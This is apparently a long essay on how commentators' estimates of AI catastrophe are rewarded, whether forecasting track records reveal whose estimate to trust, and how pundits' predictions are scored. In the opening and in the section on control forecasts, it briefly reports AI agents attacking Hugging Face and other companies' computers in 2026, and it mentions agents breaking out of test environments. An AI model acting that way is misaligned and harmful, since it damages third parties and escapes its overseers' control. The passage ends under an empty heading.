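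David Sacks, an investor and a fundraiser for Trump's 2024 campaign, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. That August he declared that the doomers had been wrong, but he already had the post, so it can't have been a reward for saying so. In March 2026 he moved on to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The New York Times had counted 449 investments of his in companies with ties to AI, and Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Trump opposed slowing AI down, so Sacks's reassurance did him no harm in the White House.

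The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 made some people who had played down AI risk look careless. The Nation criticised "risk deniers" on the political left who had dismissed the incidents as marketing. Its main example was Gebru, who refused to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, saying she had not spent decades in research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real". The Nation also asked how a man who denounces his employer as he leaves could be marketing for it.

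That is a fair reply to people who called Coxon's thread a publicity stunt, but a less fair one to Bender and Gebru, who have warned for years that companies release unreliable systems without adequate supervision. Agents breaking into other companies' computers is consistent with that view. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, though Google said she had resigned. She was penalised more for criticising existing AI than most people have been for predicting that AI will kill everyone.

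By late 2026, readers who had followed the criticism had lost some respect for the people who had called the risk low. It is hard to find any of those people who lost a job, an investor or a government post over it.

### Different audiences and a partial shift

Much of what these people gained or lost depended on their audience, as one would expect if each audience judges an expert by what it already believes. Hubinger could say "above 10%" in public while working at Anthropic, where the chief executive's range also started at 10%. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible treated Coxon as part of a conspiracy because he said much the same without a number. Bender's allies distrust both Coxon and Sacks because both describe AI as enormously powerful.

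Fundraising depended less on people's estimates. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion under a chief executive who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Yann LeCun raised $1 billion after calling fears of catastrophe nonsense. Investors apparently cared about the product and the people building it, and tolerated either view.

People who warned of AI catastrophe gained attention in 2026. Before September, most senators avoided the subject of extinction. Afterwards Cruz, a Republican, called the danger frightening, and Bernie Sanders worked on legislation to pause AI development. The heads of several AI companies called for slower progress. Some of this interest lasted, although Coxon's own audience had mostly moved on by November. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is now less likely to seem eccentric than in 2023.

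The rewards in government changed much less. Trump rejected the warnings, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon continued. A researcher who wanted influence in Congress had more reason to warn of the danger at the end of the year than at the beginning, but one who wanted a White House job still had good reason to call the danger exaggerated.

The next large change may come in 2027, when Anthropic's employees can sell or give away most of their shares. Donors who believe they made their money by building AI carefully may prefer to fund people who think it is dangerous enough to need care but safe enough to build. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe would suit them better than someone who says 95% and wants the companies closed, or someone who says 0.1% and sees little need for safety research.

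## Does accuracy on other questions show whose catastrophe estimate to trust?

A listener who hears one person put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% and another put it at 0.1% could compare their track records on other questions, such as elections, energy prices or AI test results. She could then give more weight to the estimate from the more accurate forecaster. This makes sense only if skill on those questions carries over to AI catastrophe. Audiences may reward a good track record even if skill doesn't carry over, or ignore it even if skill does.

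### Two groups answering the same questions

The best evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophe estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on AI or other dangers.

Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, then showed everyone what other teams had written. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on this. They could win money for accurate forecasts on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for combining persuasive arguments with good predictions of what other participants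 would say.

The first two rows of this table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

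The experts may have been an unusual sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who were already worried may have been more willing to spend months on the subject.

### Which group AI progress surprised more

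By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
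| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Suppose a listener initially thought the two groups' views of AI progress were equally likely to be right. If she treated the four results as independent, her belief in the experts' view would rise to about 98%. But the same improvements in language models probably raised all the scores. If she therefore counted the results as one piece of evidence, her belief would rise only to between 68% and 79%, depending on which result she used.

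The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

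Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Anyone who habitually says that nothing will happen gets some credit on such questions, even without examining the evidence.

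### What a correlation near zero can show

The most accurate participants disagreed about the size of existential risk, whereas we might expect them to agree if short-run accuracy were a good guide to it. The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a listener who wants to back the best forecasters cannot tell from these data whether to move towards 3% or towards 0.38%.

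There could be a weak relationship between accuracy and risk estimates even if the measured correlation is near zero. If the institute scored all 169 people, a measured correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance, so a true correlation of 0.15 would go undetected about half the time. Luck in the scores would also shrink the measured correlation. For example, if luck accounted for half of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.14. But a correlation that small would do little to help a listener decide whose estimate to trust, because accuracy would explain only a few percent of the variation in people's estimates.

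Participants' scores also depended partly on questions about many other fields, including bioweapons, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still have an ordinary score. The results don't show that accuracy never matters. Everyone in the tournament was fairly good at forecasting, and comparing them with each other can't show how they differ from very poor forecasters. Members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages, which is a good reason not to rely on their figures.

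The result also has a simpler explanation. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage one reader quoted under the announcement. When people make the same short-run forecasts, the outcomes cannot show which of them is the better forecaster, however many questions resolve.

Another reader noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all done well in Scott Alexander's annual prediction contests, and that all three put the risk from AI above the average superforecaster's figure. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and he might have noticed it because he agreed with them. Still, it shows that trusting the people with the best records can give different answers depending on whose records one consults.

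Some analysts have still had to choose between the two groups' estimates. Clancy, who worked for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, asked whether faster science does more good than harm if it also makes engineered pandemics easier. He calculated that the experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction from such pandemics was 140 times the superforecasters'. Speeding up science could be a mistake on the experts' figures for anyone who values the future at more than a hundred years of present welfare, but on the superforecasters' it would be worthwhile unless one valued the distant future extremely highly. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters in May 2024, before the institute had found that their short-run accuracy was no better than the experts'.

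### People who predict each other well

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit existential risk poorly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The tournament therefore also tested how well participants could predict each other's forecasts, which the organisers call intersubjective accuracy. They can measure this skill immediately and hope it will be an early sign of who makes reliable long-range forecasts.

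Participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This result could arise even if the reassurers were wrong about the risk, though it appears to support them.

Suppose the median participant says 1%, and everyone assumes that the others think as they do. Someone who believes 1% will predict the group's median perfectly, while someone who believes 20% will miss it by 19 points. If the group's median were 20%, the person who believed 20% would predict it perfectly instead, though the danger would be the same. People may do well on this test simply because many other participants share their view.

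Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. That should somewhat lower a listener's trust in these believers, because their view has less support among informed people than they think. But this is a mistake about other people's opinions, and the believers may still know more about AI than the people they misjudged.

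The same participants gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think once "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback" recede. If so, concern for their reputation restrained them only on questions that would soon resolve. But someone who honestly thinks that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would show the same pattern. The lack of feedback would also free someone who confidently reassures others to put the probability of catastrophe near zero.

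### When one spectacular success is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010) showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Yet audiences listen to the next prediction of someone who foresaw a crash or a boom.

The earlier growth example, in which everyone expected 2%, shows how this can happen. A careful forecaster gives that expectation and her own evidence equal weight. An excitable one announces only what her own evidence suggests, so her average squared error is twice as large.

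Suppose growth turns out to be 5%. The excitable forecaster had a 38% chance of coming within half a point of that figure, and the careful one had only about a 2% chance. Even if only one forecaster in ten is excitable, about 65% of those who predicted the boom will be excitable, so an editor who promotes the forecasters who predicted it will mostly promote people with worse judgement.

Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. They used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) explained that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst record overall. He also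 mentioned a forecaster who had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in earlier surveys. In *That guy who called the big one*, Keohane (2011) used Denrell and Fang's work to question Nouriel Roubini's fame.

The argument depends on forecasters having evidence of similar quality. If a few know far more than the rest, they will also make bold forecasts that turn out right, and a listener who dismisses every bold success will overlook them. She can distinguish them from forecasters who were lucky only by looking at all of their forecasts, including the bold ones that failed.

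Someone who expected rapid AI progress before most people did may have had insight, or may just tend to expect dramatic change. The same doubt would apply to a sceptic who correctly predicted a sudden collapse in AI investment. A commentator who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% has not made a bold prediction of this kind, because she expects that catastrophe won't happen.

### The argument over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

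In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay implying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought the essay alarmed readers more than its arguments justified, because so many of them deferred to Yudkowsky. His reply, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), describes some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

Two of them had clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

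Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers with little computing power having a crucial insight and building an AI that rewrote itself. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that the economy might then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. AI companies have instead advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data.

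Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He did not count Yudkowsky's other bold predictions, so readers cannot tell whether two clear failures make a bad record or a good one. In later reflections under the post, he conceded that he had not shown how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserved compared with other researchers'. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky, unlike most young people, had started an organisation to prevent the disaster he foresaw.

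The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground will always have mixed track records. Researchers who never make bold claims avoid visible errors, so marking down everyone who has made such errors would favour those who contribute least. Ngo advised people to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his general view of the problem very seriously.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that the exact probability matters to anyone who has to act on it. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth as much, because AI would almost certainly kill the people saved. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among a few serious views of the world, in which case the precise figure matters less.

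Both are partly right. Originality is valuable when deciding which dangers to think about, and Yudkowsky was early to a subject that many experts now take seriously. But someone choosing whose probability to trust should look for calibration, meaning that events a person gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. Garfinkel adds that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so before the evidence justified it, which is close to Denrell and Fang's point.

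This dispute is one of the few cases in which an audience openly adjusted someone's reputation based on their track record. Ngo and Shah disagreed about almost everything else, but both thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, and neither took his probabilities literally. The discussion hurt his reputation as a thinker less than it hurt the credibility of his estimates.

Hanson, the sceptic in the 2008 debate, has a mixed record, so a critic could make him seem wise or foolish by choosing which example to cite. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits later progress better because Hanson stressed computing power and what he called content, roughly data, though he did not foresee the methods behind today's AI either. Hanson has done worse on the speed of progress. In a 2012 blog post, he reported asking AI experts how far their own fields had come towards human ability in twenty years.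 They typically said 5 to 10%, and he inferred that human-level AI might be two to four centuries away. That forecast has not been proved wrong, but it now looks far too slow.

### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation owes more to predictions that people could check. In a 2021 blog post, he described what he expected from AI over the next five years. When Astral Codex Ten introduced his scenario *AI 2027*, it opened with that earlier post and said, "He got it all right," then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, both earlier than he had predicted. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. The essay used his success in predicting AI capabilities to recommend a scenario with two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone.

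In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
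| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, such as the prediction that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. These predictions are harder to grade, and some were easy to get right because they described what AI companies were already doing.

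The authors reported the less flattering average, though grading their own forecasts gave them a motive to be generous. They averaged by category, and a simple average of the individual predictions would have given 75%. They also admitted that a graph they had published mistakenly showed AI handling long coding tasks sooner than their model implied. Actual progress on those tasks ran at 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph and 104% of the pace in a corrected one.

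For 2025, then, a rival who had predicted progress at half AI 2027's speed would have come closer on the overall measure than AI 2027 did, while one who had predicted no progress would have done much worse. The forecasting company FutureSearch had studied AI 2027's models and concluded that AI able to outdo human programmers would take longer to arrive than AI 2027 predicted. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that the scenario had seemed farfetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now looked "scarily close" to reality. People who expected slower progress rarely publish this kind of check on their own predictions.

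AI 2027 was also not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full, so a fair assessment of the authors would consider their stated probabilities as well as the story.

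A grade of 65% does not seem to have hurt Kokotajlo. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. By then AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, so the senators may have invited Kokotajlo more because of the news than because of his record.

### Forecasting what AI can do and whether people can control it

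One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, noticed that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* left out claims that a model is aligned with its makers' intentions. The paper could compare predicted test scores and revenue with the actual figures, but nobody can grade a claim about alignment "until something goes properly wrong."

The omission matters because a stated probability of AI catastrophe depends on control as well as capability. Two forecasters might both give superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. If one thinks it would have a 50% chance of bringing catastrophe and the other thinks 1%, they will state probabilities of 15% and 0.3%. Every test result before 2035 could match what both predicted without giving a listener any reason to prefer either estimate.

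Even the superforecasters' poor accuracy on AI progress supports only a limited upward correction to their estimate. Suppose their 0.38% rested on a 50% chance that dangerously capable AI would exist by 2100. If they became certain that it would, their estimate would double to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. They might raise it further if they thought faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe, but the test did not measure their judgement about whether AI can be controlled.

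Accuracy on one question may not carry over even to a closely related one. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a model of when transformative AI might arrive. Scott Alexander's review, as quoted on LessWrong, found that she had forecast AI spending and the price of computing power well, but had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the true rate was around 200%. If skill at forecasting the price of computing power did not carry over to algorithms, it may carry over even less to forecasting whether people can control a machine smarter than they are.

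People can also agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect human-level AI to come late because she doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Rapidly rising scores would not count against such a person's forecast.

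Questions about control would be more informative, such as how often AI agents will break out of their test environments, how quickly developers will notice, and whether new training methods will reduce the problem. Someone who had given a high probability to an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face would deserve more attention on these subjects than someone who had only predicted mathematics scores. But a good record of forecasting the behavior of agents that people can stop is still limited evidence of accuracy about more capable ones.

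The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A listener who started out thinking the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely should put 90% on the experts' view if he does, but should lower it only to 48% if he doesn't. Either way, she will have learned much less about whether humanity can control such a system.

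## What happens when public commentators' predictions are scored?

Anyone who wants to score the predictions of columnists, podcasters and AI critics has to work out afterwards what they predicted, by when and how confidently. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because entrants agree to the questions, deadlines and scoring rule before they start.

### Turning commentary into forecasts

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011) graded politicians, columnists and television pundits on predictions they made around the 2008 American election. The study, by five students at Hamilton College in New York State, was unusually careful.

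The scorers chose people and columns at random, because starting from famous blunders can make anyone look foolish. An earlier effort, described in The Nation's *Pundit Accountability Project*, had begun with 23 pundits chosen mostly because they were wrong so often.

Two students separately searched each person's columns or transcripts for predictions, then agreed on a final list. They dropped anything they could not test, such as Maureen Dowd's remark that "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary". They also dropped predictions that depended on a condition that was never met.

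Next, the scorers used a dictionary to turn phrases into numbers from 1 (it cannot happen) to 5 (it certainly will), with 3 for hedges. Other scorers convert words into probabilities, and the probability they choose can greatly affect the score. Suppose a commentator says a company's sales target is so absurd that somebody should be fired, and the company then meets it. A scorer might take the remark to mean a 1% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The second reading would barely raise the Brier score, from about 0.98 to 1, but it would triple the logarithmic penalty, from 4.6 to 13.8.

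Scorers also have to account for how difficult the predictions are. Someone who gives ten bold predictions a 90% chance and gets them all wrong has an average Brier score of 0.81. If she adds 90 trivial predictions at 99% and they all come true, her average improves to 0.08. This makes her look like a good forecaster, because answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Scorers can prevent this by comparing her with someone who answered the same questions, or by leaving out trivial predictions, though they may disagree about which ones are trivial.

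Honest scorers can grade the same prediction differently. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is one of the most widely cited AI sceptics. A Reddit user read one of his forecasts as saying that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, and marked it as a failure because OpenAI survived. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu found that Zitron's original post said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Luu thinks events did not prove Zitron wrong. He didn't count the forecast as a success either, because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. Another scorer could fairly count it as a success. The Reddit user could defend the failing grade by replying that Zitron's readers came away expecting a collapse.

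### Politicians, pundits and stock market gurus

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for numbers. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, and had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining, keeping or losing strength at the next election. Experts rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

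In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that the experts forecast better than other people but worse than simple algorithms, though people often summarise the result as "experts are terrible forecasters". The investment research firm CXO Advisory reports that the experts did about as well as professionals forecasting outside their own fields, and better than undergraduates. Experts who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

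Accounts of Tetlock's findings on fame differ. Donaldson and colleagues report that popularity made experts more confident but no more accurate, while Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, says the most famous experts made the worst forecasts. In both accounts, the media were not selecting experts for accuracy. Fame may have made experts overconfident, or journalists may have preferred experts who already were. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

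Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so their scores could not affect their reputations. The Hamilton students published the names of the people they scored. They gave each person a point for every correct prediction, subtracted a point for every wrong one and gave nothing for a hedge, then converted the average to a scale from −10 to 10.

| Person | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
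| Paul Krugman, columnist | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| George Will, columnist | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Sam Donaldson, television pundit | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 |
| Lindsey Graham, senator | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 |
| Cal Thomas, columnist | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 |

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* covers 472 predictions by 26 people. Six people did significantly better than a coin toss and four did significantly worse, while the other 16 results could have been chance. The college announced this under the headline *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, which overstates the finding. Several people had made ten or fewer testable predictions, and with only ten, a pundit who is right 70% of the time would do significantly better than a coin toss only about 15% of the time.

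Two of the four bad results also look doubtful. When the students compared the commentators' predictions with coin flips, they counted every hedge as a failure, so they found Will worse than chance although he was right more often than wrong. Without the hedges, only Graham and Thomas would clearly have done worse than a coin.

Five of the six people who predicted better than a coin flip were Democrats or liberal columnists, in a year when the Democrats won. The students concluded that liberals were better at predicting, but many of the predictions depended on the same election. AI commentators who expect rapid progress will likewise look skilful after a year of rapid progress, however they arrived at their view.

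CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* collected 6,582 public forecasts of American share prices, made by 68 well-known forecasters between 1998 and 2012. It excluded those too vague to grade and adjusted for the market's usual rise. For example, an optimistic six-month forecast counted as wrong if shares rose by only 1%, because they normally rise by about 4% in that time. Overall, 46.9% of the forecasts were right.

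In CXO Advisory's grading, the best forecaster, David Nassar, was right 68% of the time and the worst, Robert Prechter, 21%. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* notes that Nassar made only 44 forecasts, over 18 months, and that CXO's founder, Steve LeCompte, gathered all the gurus' forecasts by himself. CXO acknowledges that hostility towards gurus could have biased the grades and may be one reason the average accuracy fell below 50%.

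Bailey, Borwein and colleagues later ranked the same people again, giving more weight to difficult forecasts. Under the weights that CXO Advisory lists, a specific forecast for the next year counts eight times as much as a less specific one for the next week. PunditTracker, a website that Sanjay Ayer founded, adjusted for difficulty by asking visitors to vote on how likely each prediction seemed. It then calculated what a reader would have earned by betting a dollar on every prediction, with correct predictions earning more if voters had thought them unlikely. The site stopped publishing grades within a few years.

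### Three grades for Ray Kurzweil

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts were worth taking seriously. Arb Research, a consultancy, graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Karnofsky discusses the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and his correct predictions were unimpressive. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, but his predictions were less striking. Karnofsky admits that he had no clear benchmark for "fine" or "bad".

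The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass people within decades, has claimed that 86% of his 147 predictions came true, counting 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct". The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu checked that list and found that only 7% of the predictions on it were right. The list may not have contained the same 147 predictions, so Luu's result does not directly refute Kurzweil's claim.

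*Assessing Kurzweil* reports a result between the two: no more than 50% of Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, and slightly more than a tenth could not be judged true or false. It adds that even 30% would be far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), several volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements and agreed with each other only moderately.

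Much of the difference comes from predictions that were partly right. Karnofsky counts a "weakly true" prediction as a success. Luu, as quoted in *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, thinks anything short of "true" is false as written. Luu's standard is better for testing a claim of 86% accuracy, but a forecaster who got the direction right and the date slightly wrong can look no better under it than one who got everything wrong.

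### Scoring people who talk about AI

Luu's 2026 review of Zitron concludes that his predictions and reasoning have generally been wrong. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. He also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

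These figures are easy to check, but Luu's overall verdict is less reliable. He chose Zitron because he was curious about a prominent sceptic, had ChatGPT suggest predictions, and decided alone which to keep and how to grade them. He writes that a team of independent graders would do better, and that his post almost certainly contains mistakes. He has already corrected one, where he took a prediction to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5.

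The review also can't show that sceptics are worse forecasters than enthusiasts, because it covers only one sceptic. In his earlier review, Luu found that Kurzweil and other futurists who expected too much progress had poor records as well. In his view, both Kurzweil and Zitron respond to a failed prediction by making a similar one with a later date.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition as hits, partial hits or misses. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

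| How partial hits count | Accuracy, all 69 predictions | Accuracy, the ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

The report gives a reason for each grade and tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Its predictions about what AI companies would do were more accurate (75%, with half credit for partial hits) than its predictions about investment or geopolitics (38% each). Most of its misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but that happened later.

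It's hard to say whether 48% is good, because the authors did not state probabilities. Their record would be excellent if each event had a 30% chance, but poor if each had a 60% chance. They say most of the events were unlikely, which is plausible, but nobody recorded the odds at the time.

### Letting language models do the grading

Collecting and grading statements takes so much work that few people do it for long. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes having a language model collect a public figure's statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check a sample of each. A browser tool would then show readers how reliable that person had been. Forethought estimates that each assessment would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

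For vague claims, it suggests averaging the scores for each plausible reading. If a model rated "OpenAI will collapse" and "OpenAI will collapse or raise money" as equally likely readings of Zitron's prediction, he would get half a point. That score hides the disagreement that made the prediction hard to grade.

Forethought expects that errors can be made small enough for the ratings to be useful, but it gives no measured error rate. In a similar test in 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model check individual factual statements with web searches. The model agreed with human raters 72% of the time, and it was right in 76 of the 100 disagreements the researchers examined. Models have improved greatly since then, but checking a fact is easier than deciding whether a loosely worded prediction came true.

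Luu's experience suggests that models can be useful checkers even when their errors are biased. ChatGPT and Claude found real mistakes when they checked his draft, though ChatGPT also objected to some of his jokes. When ChatGPT misread Zitron's posts, it usually made a prediction look wrong when it was not.

One-sided grading errors matter more than random ones. Suppose one commentator is right 80% of the time and another 60%. A grader who gets a random tenth of the verdicts wrong will score them at 74% and 58%, so the better commentator still scores higher. If the grader instead marks a quarter of the better commentator's correct predictions as wrong and makes no other mistakes, both will score 60%.

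People also have to trust whoever runs the system. The Intercept (2026) reports that Aron D'Souza, who was behind the lawsuit that destroyed the publisher Gawker Media, launched a "private AI tribunal" in the spring to judge disputed claims in the press. He took the site down in late May, saying it would be rebuilt after feedback. The tribunal judged facts rather than predictions, but anyone who scores commentators will have to convince people that the ratings don't just reflect the owner's grudges.

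### Whether a bad score costs anything

The best evidence that scoring changes what people say comes from politics. Before the 2012 elections, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran an experiment on 1,169 American state legislators in nine states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. They sent some legislators letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. The rest received a neutral letter or none. Just over 1% of the warned legislators received a negative rating or had their accuracy publicly questioned, compared with just under 3% of the others.

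The relative effect is large, but it is based on about two dozen legislators. The warned legislators may have become more accurate, or they may have given fact-checkers less to check. They also faced an election within weeks, whereas an AI commentator may go years before having to answer for a forecast.

Audiences seem less responsive. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues showed people a correction of Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked him no less.

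There is even less evidence about employers. CXO Advisory graded 62 forecasts by the television presenter Jim Cramer and found 46.8% of them right. He kept his nightly programme on CNBC for years afterwards. The firm suspected that journalists start quoting a forecaster after a dramatic success and stop after a run of failures. If so, failures have some effect on careers, but the firm did not measure that effect.

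Luu read many online discussions to find out why people still believe Zitron. Some defenders said that critics had ignored Zitron's other points. Others denied that he had made the failed predictions or said he was only early. Several people told Luu that he worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, which he doesn't. An audience that already agrees with a commentator may think less of whoever reports a bad score.

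Checking claims also takes far longer than making them. Luu estimates that, even if he already had all the facts, he would need 30 to 60 minutes to answer 90 seconds of one of Zitron's talks, or 20 to 40 times as long.

Many followers want something other than forecasts, such as people who share their anger or an argument to use against someone else. The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, thinks crisp, extreme positions attract the most attention, and that this attention pushes commentators to become more extreme. But calm commentators can succeed too. Luu's example is Simon Willison, who writes calmly about AI for programmers and earns enough from sponsors to work full-time on his own software. Followers may also have good reasons to stay, since someone who is bad at predicting what AI companies will do can still be a useful critic of them.

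### How commentators can avoid being scored

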